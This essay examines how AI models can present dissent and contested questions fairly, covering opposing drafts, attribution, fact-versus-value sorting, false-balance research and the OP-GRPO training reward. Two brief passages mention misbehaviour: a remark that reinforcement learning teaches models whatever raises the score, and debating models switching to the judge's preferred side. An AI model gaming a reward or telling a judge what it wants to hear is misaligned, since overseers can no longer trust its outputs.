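Because a language model generates each word based on the text so far, arguments it writes after a conclusion may only rationalize it. Drafting the opposing cases first should help, but a model can also write two careful drafts and then reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on them. To check for this, a tester has to intervene, for instance by replacing the stronger draft with a weak one and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

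*Against Homogeneous Consensus*, a position paper about scientific discovery, proposes dividing the work between a Proposer that favours the accepted view and a Challenger that tries to falsify it. In the paper's illustrative example, this arrangement raises the hypothesis that infection contributes to Alzheimer's disease. The paper recommends that the two agents differ in more than their instructions, which is sensible because a single system playing both roles may overlook the same objection in each, much as a Vatican relator might when he writes the whole file on a candidate for sainthood.

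The CIA needed a trigger because it had few senior officers to spare. A model can produce an objection in seconds, but it still needs a trigger because readers will learn to skip objections that appear under every answer. Wilson's condition about controversy matters more here than it did at the CIA, because a user alone with an assistant has no colleagues to object. When a topic is controversial, the assistant should look up what real opponents say before inventing its own objection.

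### Reading agreement and reporting support

A developer might have several models discuss a question to find out whether it is contested. The finding in the title of *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) is a reason to give the models' agreement little weight. The independence check can also cast doubt on settled facts, so a tester needs examples of both well-founded and copied agreement.

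Reporting how widely people hold a view is difficult because a percentage means little until the reader knows whose opinions it describes. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, one in which 80% prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50% right. An assistant could likewise report correctly that half of a town supports a plan but attribute the support to the wrong half.

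OpenAI's rules call for giving each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. These can conflict when a popular belief has weak evidence. An assistant that states separately how widely a position is accepted and how strong its evidence is tells the reader more than one that reflects both only in how much space it gives the position.

Persistence requires a model to distinguish a user's displeasure from evidence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning vague or noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. But a user who pushes back may be right, and never changing its assessment is no better for a model than always giving in. If the user supplies good evidence against a dissenting view, the model should change its assessment of that view but still report that people hold it, just as court records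 keep an outvoted judge's opinion.

### What does not carry over

Tenure protects a dissenter from retaliation. Several American agencies have official channels through which employees can disagree with policy. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), most of these agencies forbid retaliation, but fear of it has often deterred employees from using the channels. A model has no career to lose. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, see this as an opportunity for research teams. If software raises disagreements as a routine step, no junior member has to face the social consequences of contradicting a senior one.

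However, a developer can retrain a model whose objections annoy customers, so any equivalent of tenure would have to restrain the developer. A modest version would be a commitment to publish how well each new release keeps dissent on the record under pressure, though this is only an inference from the courts.

A model also has no personal reputation at stake. A judge who dissents foolishly loses standing, so readers can infer from her dissent that she takes the objection seriously. A model can object to anything without that risk, so readers can infer nothing from the mere fact that it objected. Its objection needs to be supported by evidence or held by actual people.

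The students in Munich corrected one another by sharing facts that only one of them knew. A model mostly has only what somebody has written down and what the user provides. If only the people who drive a certain road know that it floods every winter, the model lacks that information. It can still point out that the information is missing and suggest whom to ask, which is a useful behaviour.

Anthropic's constitution says that honesty sometimes requires courage, and gives examples such as disagreeing with experts for good reason and telling people things they may not want to hear. A model can do both, and a tester can count how often it does. But the model risks nothing by disagreeing, so it lacks whatever persuasive force a human dissenter gains from taking a risk.

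*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, notes that research on human psychology does not show that language models share human mechanisms. In its experiments, institutional rules helped more than extra intelligence when they removed an obstacle that intelligence alone could not. Capable models sometimes made the rules unnecessary, so a developer should compare each target behaviour with the simpler option of using a better model. A better model may well make opposing drafts redundant, but it probably won't replace attribution, because even a very capable model cannot deduce how many villagers oppose a plan.

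### Whether a model can dissent sincerely

A sceptic could accept all seven targets and still object that a model dissents only because someone prompted or trained it to, so all its dissent is assigned. If users respond as people did to Nemeth's devil's advocates, the assistant's objections could make them more stubborn.

One response is that models do have views. Anthropic's constitution treats Claude as capable of both sincere and performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative one, such as a persuasive essay written on request, is one that both parties know doesn't directly express the speaker's views. The debates run by Carro and colleagues might seem to support the claim that models have views, because models won more often when they defended the stance they had taken beforehand.

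That result may instead reflect the judge's own leanings. The judge was another language model, and in debates where both sides spoke at once, it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, largely regardless of which models were arguing. If it shared the debaters' leanings, the side they believed would win more often even if belief added nothing to their arguments. The debaters also often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own when the researchers described the judge as likely to disagree with them. This may have been a tactic, since they were trying to persuade, but a committed dissenter would have kept defending its own view.

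Even if a model believes its own objections, that may not be enough. Nemeth's advocates were less effective than sincere dissenters even when the group knew that they believed their case. Users may likewise discount an assistant's objections because they know a company built it to behave as it does.

A better reply is that an assistant can report other people's sincere dissent. If parents oppose the closure of a hospital, an accurate report conveys an objection they really hold. This suits contested questions especially well, because people disagree about them by definition.

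The reply depends on the reader knowing that the dissenters exist. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two tools for groups in which some members have more power than others. One generates its own counterarguments. The other lets a member who disagrees send it a private message, which it rewrites and presents to the group as one of its own ideas to protect the sender. The group may therefore give a sincere objection less weight than it deserves, because it seems to come from a system assigned to disagree. In a public dispute, an assistant can usually avoid this trade-off by naming a group rather than individuals, but the group's members still cannot correct the assistant's summary or answer its reply.

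The other reply is that insincere argument has value. The philosopher Agnes Callard defends it in The Point, beginning with a class discussion in 1993. She persuaded her fellow students to ban devil's advocacy by arguing that nobody should take seriously a speaker who does not believe what she is saying, though Callard did not believe this herself. The story shows that an insincere argument can win, but it does not answer Nemeth, because her classmates thought she meant it.

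Her serious argument is that the devil's advocate checks a group's dominant view by maintaining a subordinate one that nobody needs to believe. A defence lawyer tests the prosecution's case in the same way, whether or not the lawyer thinks the client is innocent. Because advocates are not trying to fit in, they are also free to look for information the others have not shared. Her historical evidence, the surge of canonizations after 1983, is weak, but her argument does not depend on it. She also warns that people who appoint themselves to the role tend to go too far, because no office restrains them. That is another reason to tie a model's challenges to a trigger.

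A model may do this job better than a person. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to be devil's advocates struggled to argue for what they did not believe and could make superficial points. The ratings in Carro's study suggest that models do not have this difficulty. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts* also cites an experiment in which a language model playing devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under some conditions, although those predictions had answers that researchers could check.

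Reporting sincere dissent shows readers where people stand, while an assigned challenge tests a conclusion before anyone relies on it, so the assistant has to say which it is offering. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gets this wrong, though its instructions are otherwise careful. Its devil's advocate, built for groups choosing among applicants, must identify the group's favourite, make a strong factual case for another applicant, invent nothing and stay within 75 words. But it must not say what type of intervention it is making, so the group may not realize that the objection is an exercise.

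### One question, three answers

Suppose a town councillor asks an assistant whether to support closing the local maternity unit and sending women to a regional hospital 50 minutes away. She attaches three reports, all of which recommend closure. The town, the figures and the answers below are invented. A blended answer might read:

> Moving births to the regional hospital can make them safer, but access matters too. The best approach is to phase in the move, with good transport and continued local check-ups, so that families gain specialist care without losing local support.

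A two-sided list might read:

> For closure:
> - The regional hospital has specialists on duty at all hours.
> - Small units struggle to recruit staff.
>
> Against closure:
> - Longer journeys could be dangerous in an emergency.
> - Many families want to give birth close to home.
>
> The council will have to weigh safety against access.

For the third answer, the assistant first drafts the case for closure and the case against it separately. Because a mistake could cost lives, it then attacks its own draft conclusion and discovers that nobody has studied the journey. It writes:

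> I would back closing the unit only if the health board first shows that women in labour will reach the regional hospital in time. Supporters of closure argue that some emergencies need a surgeon and an anaesthetist within minutes, and that a unit with one birth a day cannot keep both there overnight. Of the 38 obstetricians who answered the board's consultation, 31 took this view. The strongest objection comes from parents in the outlying villages, who say closure would move the danger to the road, far from any doctor. In the council's survey, 62% of residents and 81% of villagers wanted to keep the unit. The parents have a point, because nobody has measured this risk, and that is why my answer depends on journey times. But their argument does not make the present unit safe at night. Some local midwives would keep a midwife-led unit for low-risk births, though I found no figures on how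 many. All three reports you sent recommend closure, but they rely on the same hospital data, so I count them as one piece of evidence, and none of them covers births on the way to hospital.

The councillor replies that the villagers are just being sentimental, and asks for a short summary to send to her colleagues. She has offered no new evidence, so the assistant keeps the objection:

> I would back closure if the board can show that the journey is safe. Parents in the villages object that closing moves the danger to the road, and nobody has measured that risk yet.

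| Target | Blended answer | Two-sided list | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair statement | No; it gives nobody's view | Partly; the last line turns a safety objection into one about access | Probably, but the villagers would have to confirm it |
| Reply | No | No; it reaches no conclusion | Yes; the objection adds a condition |
| Opposing drafts | The text cannot show this | The text cannot show this | Yes, in the assistant's working |
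| Triggered challenge | No sign of one | No sign of one | Yes, though a tester would also need a routine question for comparison |
| Independence check | No | No | Yes |
| Attribution | No | Only "many families" | Yes, with one gap admitted |
| Persistence | It has no dissent to keep | Depends on the next answer | Yes, in the summary |
| Length of first answer | 39 words | 46 words | 193 words |

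The list looks fair and is better than the blended answer, but its closing line is seriously misleading. The villagers are worried about safety, and a councillor who read only that line would think they preferred convenience.

The third answer is about five times as long as the blended one. At 240 words a minute, it takes 48 seconds to read instead of 10, which is reasonable for a decision about a maternity unit but far too long for one about park benches. Three target behaviours account for just over half of its length: saying how many people hold each view takes 36 words, checking the reports takes 34 and replying to the villagers takes 32. The opposing drafts add no reading time, although the developer pays to run them.

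If space is short, the conclusion, the villagers' objection and a trimmed reply would fit within the 75-word limit for the hiring groups' devil's advocate. The assistant could offer the figures and the note on the reports as a follow-up. The third answer also benefits from the consultation and survey included in the example. On many real questions nobody has collected figures, and an honest assistant would have to say it found none, as it does about the midwives.

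## Deciding which questions are contested and whose views count

All seven target behaviours assume that the assistant knows when a question is contested. This is often hard to tell, because one question can combine a fact that evidence has settled, an effect that researchers still dispute and a choice that no evidence could settle. If the assistant classifies the question as a whole, it will either cast doubt on the fact by treating it as contested or hide the choice by treating it as settled.

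### Split first, then sort

The assistant should therefore list the claims someone would have to accept to answer yes, and sort each one separately. If the informed people who disagree about a claim would still disagree even if they had the same priorities, they are arguing about facts. If they would still disagree even if they accepted the same facts, they are arguing about values.

| Still disagree with the same priorities? | Still disagree with the same facts? | Type | What the assistant should do |
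|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Settled fact | Give the answer and the main evidence; if the user has probably met a contrary claim, explain why it fails |
| Yes | No | Live expert dispute | Say which way the evidence leans, give the best objection, and say what finding would decide it |
| No | Yes | Value dispute | Describe the competing priorities, who holds them, and what follows from each |
| Yes | Yes | Mixture | Split it again |

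This proposed procedure is untested, though others have suggested something similar. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a reader argues that a model should separate empirical claims from value judgments instead of "just presenting 'both sides'".

Deciding whose disagreement counts as informed is difficult. When the people who have examined the evidence agree on a fact, a loud public quarrel does not make it uncertain. An institution can issue or withdraw a judgment for reasons that outsiders cannot check, as with the CIA's retracted reports, so an official statement does not make a fact certain. Before the assistant calls a claim settled, it should look for the strongest recent objection from anyone who works on the subject and see whether specialists have answered it. It should also check that the specialists' agreement rests on more than one body of evidence.

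### One question with three parts

Suppose a parent asks whether schools should require measles vaccination. The question contains a settled fact (the vaccine is effective and does not cause autism), a live dispute (how much a requirement adds to voluntary measures) and a value dispute (whether the state may overrule parents). An invented answer might read:

> Two doses of the measles vaccine protect about 97% of people, and large studies have found no link with autism. Whether a school requirement is the best way to get children vaccinated is less certain. Requirements usually raise vaccination rates, but researchers disagree about how much they add where clinics are free and parents get reminders, and about whether they harden some parents' opposition. The remaining disagreement is about values. Some people think the state may require vaccination because an infected child can endanger a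 baby too young for the vaccine. Others think parents should make medical decisions for their children, even if some choose badly. For people who hold the first view, the case for a requirement depends on how well voluntary schemes work, but better evidence about that may not change the minds of those who hold the second.

The answer here spends only half a sentence on autism and doesn't argue for the discredited view that the vaccine causes it. A parent who opposes the requirement only because of autism has made a factual mistake, so that objection belongs in the first part of the answer. But the assistant must not attribute the mistake to everyone who opposes the requirement, because many of them accept that the vaccine is safe. The parent can learn from the last two sentences which evidence matters to whom, which a list of points for and against would not show.

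Sometimes the question itself contains a false premise, as when a user asks what schools should do "given that the vaccine causes autism". The assistant then has to correct the premise before it describes any dispute. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises among the changes the company made to its rules that August.

### How balance misleads readers who have the figures

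An assistant that quotes both sides of a question may mislead readers about how much experts agree, even if it also says how many experts take each side. Koehler (2016) tested for this effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* All participants saw a table showing how a panel of experts had divided. Depending on the experiment, the experts were economists responding to a policy statement or critics reviewing a film. Some participants saw only the table. Others also read a comment from one expert on each side and an explanation of how Koehler had chosen the comments.

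The comments added nothing to the count, so they should not have changed anyone's estimate of how much the experts agreed. But people who read them distinguished less sharply between topics with a strong consensus and topics without one. They also perceived less agreement overall and were less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports a drop of about one-third in readers who saw a consensus.

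Koehler offers several possible explanations without testing which is right. One is that two opposing comments make people think of two camps, which pulls their estimates toward an even split. For example, if 95% of experts agree on one issue and 60% on another, readers who move each figure a quarter of the way toward 50% will perceive about 84% and 57.5%. The gap between the two issues then shrinks from 35 points to about 26. Another explanation is that people do not allow for how an example was chosen. In an older experiment that Koehler describes, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard generalized to other guards, even though they knew the interviewer had picked him for his unusual cruelty.

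Later work on climate reporting found a partial remedy. In a study announced by Northwestern University (2022), coverage of both sides could lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, the university's account of the study, reports that it made no difference who voiced the contrarian view, but that people gave the view less weight after reading a statement that emphasized the consensus.

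This is compatible with Koehler's result because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler found that opposing comments still distort perceptions when readers have the figures, while the climate researchers found that a statement of consensus helps readers who meet a contrarian. A statement of consensus can therefore reduce the damage without removing it. On a settled question, an assistant does better to state the consensus in words and leave out the contrarian's case unless the user needs it. If it includes that case, it should immediately say why specialists reject it. Koehler's experiments included no such reply, so they do not show how much it would help.

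### Calling a live dispute settled

The opposite error, treating a contested question as settled, can be just as harmful. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as a "fact" on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. Some scientists who study airborne particles already disagreed, and in July, 239 scientists publicly urged health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. The organization later accepted that the virus could spread through the air over longer distances indoors. An assistant that had relied on the original post would have confidently told users that the virus was not airborne, giving them no reason to ventilate their rooms.

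Many of the objections came from physicists and engineers outside the medical specialty that advised on infection control. An assistant that consults only the most obvious experts can miss a dispute, so it should also search for objections in neighbouring fields.

How sure should the assistant be before it calls something settled? Let $q$ be the chance that the dispute is live, $C_s$ the cost of wrongly calling it settled and $C_b$ the cost of wrongly presenting it as live. Presenting it as live has an expected cost of $(1-q)C_b$, and calling it settled has an expected cost of $qC_s$. Presenting it as live is therefore better when

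$$q > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_s}$$

Let $q$ be the probability that a question is contested. If wrongly calling the question settled would do four times as much harm as wrongly calling it disputed, the assistant should report a dispute whenever $q$ exceeds 20%. If false balance would do four times as much harm, as it might with a vaccine during an outbreak, the threshold rises to 80%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but they differ between topics, so no single threshold suits all of them. An assistant can often avoid choosing between "settled" and "disputed" by reporting degrees of agreement, for example by saying that most specialists reject a claim but that one group has an objection nobody has yet answered.

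### What the written rules say

OpenAI's October 2025 rules distinguish factual questions from moral ones. On a factual question, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Where no valid opposing view exists, it should answer without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". The rules also forbid avoiding a topic just because it is controversial.

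This is a sensible start, but it puts whole questions into single categories. Euthanasia is classed as a moral question, but people also disagree about whether legalizing it has led to pressure on disabled or elderly patients, which is an empirical question. A model that treats the whole subject as a matter of perspective may never look for the evidence.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the new version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains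 that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 rules had the same weakness. For example, they illustrated a question with a clear answer by asking whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

Anthropic's constitution comes closer to sorting questions by why people disagree about them. It asks Claude to hold back its own opinions mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, even if some people won't like the answer.

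OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on how to divide attention between views. As the previous section described, OpenAI wants each position to get attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Anthropic says it aims for "political even-handedness", which means treating competing viewpoints with "equal depth" (Fortune, 2025). Proportional attention suits a factual dispute, where a weak position deserves less space, but in a value dispute it can give too little space to a minority view whose reasons are as good as any other's. Equal depth protects that minority view, but it would create false balance if a developer applied it to a settled fact. A model needs to classify a question as one of fact or of value before it can follow either rule well.

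President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts, ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

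Unlike the companies' rules, the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which settles in advance how to classify a set of ideas that many informed people defend and many others reject. The order is also stricter about disclosure. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI lets an outside developer instruct a model to argue against affirmative action and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

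Political pressure affects which questions companies treat as contested, as well as what they write in their rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that Anthropic's training for neutrality reflects current political demands in the United States. A company that fears accusations of bias has an incentive to call the evidence mixed even when it isn't, because few people will call that answer partisan. Anyone who benefits from doubt can exploit this by supplying a contrary claim for the assistant to report. A developer could guard against this by publishing a sample of the questions it has classified, with its reasons, so that outsiders can object to particular cases.

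### Where to find the views

Once the assistant has identified a dispute, it needs reference views, which are human positions to check an answer against. Each of the usual sources of these views leaves something out.

| Source | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | How many people choose each position | Positions that were not among the options, and usually people's reasons |
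| Raters who disagree | Which answers different people prefer | Views that none of the candidate answers contains |
| Expert literature | The evidence and the technical objections to it | Local experience, unpublished doubts, and any special authority on values |
| Public discussion | Reasons and objections that people volunteer | How common a view is, and what people who do not post think |

Ratings are the easiest of these to misread, because two people who rank answers differently may hold different views on the subject, or one of them may just prefer shorter answers. In one exercise, OpenAI had participants rank four possible answers to a prompt by preference, and compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the company's written rules. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so it is not an independent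 check on the raters.

Kialo, a site where users build structured debates, sorts arguments into those for and against a claim. That works for "cities should expand car-free streets", but people who want expansion with exemptions have no obvious place to put their arguments. Comments on Reddit, a large discussion forum, are less structured and more varied in language, so somebody has to work out which ones express the same view.

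The sources work best in combination. The assistant can use discussions to find positions, surveys to learn how common they are and expert literature to check their factual claims. (OvertonBench and PARETO, two benchmarks that gather views in order to score answers, belong with the discussion of scoring.)

### Whose division of opinion counts

A figure for public support also depends on which population is measured. In the example from Wu and Bodhwani in the previous section, a model swaps the figures for two equal groups (80% support for option A in the first, 20% in the second) and still gets the overall split right. Total variation distance, a common measure of error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of each option. A standard test can miss the swap because this distance is 0, a perfect score, for the whole population, even though it is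 0.6 within each group.

The errors cancel exactly only because the groups are the same size. If the first group made up 70% of the population, actual support for A would be 62% and the model would predict 38%. A tester can therefore expose some hidden errors by changing the mix of groups, but checking each group directly is more reliable.

Surveys include fewer members of smaller groups, so their estimates for those groups are less precise. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a figure of 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but for a subgroup of 50 the margin is about 14. An assistant that uses such a survey to report the views of young rural women may be reporting random variation. Wu and Bodhwani also caution that a demographic label does not explain why any particular person holds a belief, so it is safer to use labels to check whose views an answer covers than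 to guess what an individual thinks.

Wu and Bodhwani's example concerns distributional pluralism, but the choice of population matters for Overton pluralism too. Suppose a developer includes only views that at least 5% of the public holds. If the only people who object to a policy are 60% of a group that makes up 5% of the public, they are 3% of the public and the developer leaves out their view. They may be the people the policy affects most, like the villagers who live far from a hospital. All four Overton assignments in Wu and Bodhwani's survey used a whole population as the standard, rather than a country or a subgroup. The research offers little guidance on when a small group's view should count.

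A reasonable default is to match the population to the claim. Specialists are the relevant group for a factual dispute. For a decision about values, the relevant groups are the people who will help make the decision and the people it will affect, and the assistant should report their views separately if they differ. It should always name the population whose views it is reporting, so that the user can ask about another.

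### How well models recognize a disagreement

An assistant also has to recognize distinct views when it reads them. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics from Kialo. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote each opinion five times in about 100 words, borrowing style and detail from Reddit comments. The researchers then mixed the passages and tested people and 12 models on three tasks, with 500 examples of each.

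| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a text exactly | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Match a passage to the opinion it came from | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Say which side most of a mixed text supports | 76.4% | 85.6% |

In the counting task, models usually found too many opinions. On the 47 texts that all 12 models failed, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% too low. One text contained eight passages but only four opinions, because four of the passages made the same point, that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity. An assistant that makes this mistake would give its user a long list of positions that seem different, though many are the same argument reworded. The list might look pluralistic while making one camp seem larger than it is.

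The models are old by current standards, and newer ones may do much better. The human results are also a reason for caution about the task itself. People counted exactly right less than half the time, and their average error of 1.01 opinions was slightly worse than the 0.94 of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Whether "trophy hunting funds conservation" and "trophy hunting benefits local communities" are one view or two depends on how finely one divides the subject, and Kialo's users made that decision for the benchmark.

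The errors on the third task are more worrying for anyone who wants an assistant to reply to objections. Of the 34 texts that every model misjudged, 20 conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. Models tended to mistake the concession for the conclusion. Good answers to contested questions often have this structure, so a model that summarizes or grades them could misreport which side they support.

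Assistants that search the web also have to judge the documents they retrieve. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the query and largely ignored whether it cited scientific references. A page that repeats the user's wording could therefore count for more than a careful review, and the assistant could misjudge whether the question is contested.

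Documents can also conflict when there is no real dispute, for instance because one is out of date. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan and colleagues (2025) had experts label the kind of conflict in each set of search results, separating outdated information and misinformation from conflicting opinions or research findings. Models often handled these conflicts badly. Their answers improved significantly when they were prompted to reason explicitly about the conflict first, but many errors remained. A developer can apply this by having the assistant check the dates and origins of its sources and sort their claims before writing.

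## Training a model, or several, to present the disagreement

A developer who has reference views can use four methods to get a model to present them: ask for them in the prompt, train the model on example answers, reward it for good answers, or have several models draft the views separately. Asking takes by far the least effort, so the other three are worth using only if they give better results.

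In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tried instructions such as "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives." A developer can change such an instruction in minutes and can use it with a model that only its owner can train. But the instructions did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers, and they often produced a rigid template ("on one hand", "on the other", "therefore").

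Other methods that require no training do more than add a sentence. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks the values relevant to a question and generates answers steered toward them. A developer can also put real people's judgments into the prompt. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model told to answer for a group may exaggerate the group's views. They suggest testing it on questions where groups hardly differ, because a model that invents a difference there is stereotyping.

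Fine-tuning a model on example answers lets a developer show it things that are hard to put into an instruction, such as what a fair concession looks like. The model learns to imitate the examples, so it also learns to miss what they miss, and it gets no feedback on what its own answers leave out.

Reinforcement learning supplies that feedback. Ordinary preference training scores answers by what raters like, but a developer can score them by other criteria. The model will then learn whatever raises the score, including behavior the developer did not intend.

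Using several models lets a developer inspect each draft and represent a missing community without retraining the main model. But it makes every answer slower and more expensive, and as Wu and Bodhwani point out, weighting the drafts cannot recover a view that none of them contains.

### How OP-GRPO scores an answer

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Their method, OP-GRPO, trains a model to present a range of views without being asked.

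The reference views come from ValuePrism, a dataset in which an OpenAI model listed values, rights and duties that bear on everyday situations, and human annotators assessed the list. Fu and colleagues rewrote each entry as a sentence beginning "In the perspective of", followed by a name and an explanation. In 16,123 of the 31,028 situations, at least one view repeated another. Fu and colleagues used a fast program to flag similar pairs, then had a language model, Qwen3-14B, judge each pair three times. They deleted a view if it was judged a duplicate at least twice. They dropped situations with only one or two views left. Where three or four remained, Qwen3-14B wrote more to bring the total to five, and people then checked the results. The share of situations without repeats rose from 48% to 91%.

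A model wrote these reference views to describe what people think, and people approved them. They are therefore weaker evidence than statements from people who hold the views. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may lean toward the values of majority groups.

Qwen3-14B also wrote 16,000 example answers for the fine-tuning stage. Each contains a list of views and a prose summary for the user. The reinforcement learning stage used 12,000 situations and mainly scored the list.

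To score the list, a program has to decide which of its views match which reference views. Fu and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a small model that converts sentences into numbers so that those with similar meanings get similar numbers. They trained it on 15,328 triples, each containing a view, a restatement and a different view, until it placed the original view closer to the restatement than to the different view. Two views can match only if their similarity is at least 0.70.

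The program also has to prevent two listed views from claiming the same reference view. Here is an invented example about car-free streets:

| | Reference: cleaner air | Reference: less noise |
|---|---|---|
| Listed: "Less traffic means healthier air" | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Listed: "With fewer cars, people breathe and sleep better" | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Before comparing views, the program masks words from the question, since they make unrelated views look alike. It then matches the listed view and reference view with the highest score in the table, removes both, and repeats the process with what is left. This matches the second listed view to noise, with a score of 0.75. If each listed view were matched to its nearest reference, both would be matched to cleaner air, and noise would count as missing.

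In a test on views that the researchers paraphrased by hand, the encoder with one-to-one matching got every match right in 94% of cases. The best of four language models did so in 82% and took 16 times as long. On questions with five reference views, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 when trained with one-to-one matching and 39.4 when trained without it.

The reward combines three quantities. Coverage and uniqueness are

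$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{reference views matched}}{\text{reference views}} \qquad r_{\text{uniq}} = \frac{\text{distinct views listed}}{\text{views listed}}$$

where near-duplicates count as one distinct view. The format reward is

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{tag}} + \phi_{\text{line}} + \phi_{\text{name}} + \phi_{\text{pen}})$$

The model earns up to 0.1 for marking the two parts correctly ($\phi_{\text{tag}}$), up to 0.05 for following the sentence template ($\phi_{\text{line}}$) and up to 0.05 for reusing the names of the views in the summary ($\phi_{\text{name}}$). It loses 0.2 if the list contains near-duplicate lines ($\phi_{\text{pen}}$). The general formula for the whole reward is

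$$R = 1.5\,r_{\text{cov}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{uniq}} + R_{\text{fmt}}$$

In the actual training, Fu and colleagues replaced the first two terms with steps, so that tiny changes in similarity would not move the reward:

| Coverage | Reward | Uniqueness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 or less | 0 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 0.3 | Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 0.6 | Above 0.8, below 1 | 0.2 |
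| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 1.2 | | |
| 0.8 or more | 1.5 | | |

### A reward worked by hand

Suppose a question has five reference views and the model lists four. Three of the four match a reference view, and the fourth nearly repeats one of those three. Coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, which earns 1.2. There are three distinct views among the four listed, so uniqueness is 0.75, which earns 0.1. If the format is otherwise perfect, it would earn 0.2, but the repetition cancels that. The total is 1.3. (Without the steps, the first two terms would come to 0.9 and 0.225, for a total of 1.125.)

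Deleting the repeated view would raise the reward to 1.7, because the response would then get the full 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for format. Replacing it with a fourth matching view would raise the reward to 2.0, the maximum.

Training does not use these totals directly. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

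If four answers earn 1.0, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.0, their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.38. The answer that earned 1.3 is about half a standard deviation below the mean, so it gets about −0.5 and training makes it less likely. In a group of weaker answers, the same text would have got a positive number and become more likely. Every word in an answer gets the same number, so training discourages the three good views along with the repeated one, and the model can learn which view lowered the reward only over many attempts. As in ordinary preference training, a penalty keeps the model close to where it started.

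### Results against prompting and Modular Pluralism

Fu and colleagues tested the models on held-out situations from the same data. They used a separate model to estimate how strongly each answer supported each reference view, and averaged these estimates on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Prompt without a request for views | Prompt with a request for views | After OP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
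| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |

Their version of Modular Pluralism, which used six 7-billion-parameter models and a 14-billion-parameter model to summarize their outputs, scored 39.2. GPT-5.4, a far larger OpenAI model, got the same score when prompted for several perspectives. The 3-billion-parameter model beat both by 19%, and its summaries averaged 327 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism.

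This is a strong result for such small models, but the test favours them. They had trained on thousands of situations with the same kind of reference views as the test, namely values, rights and duties. The other models were prompted for "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", so they were partly answering a different question. Prompting them for values, rights and duties would have made a fairer comparison.

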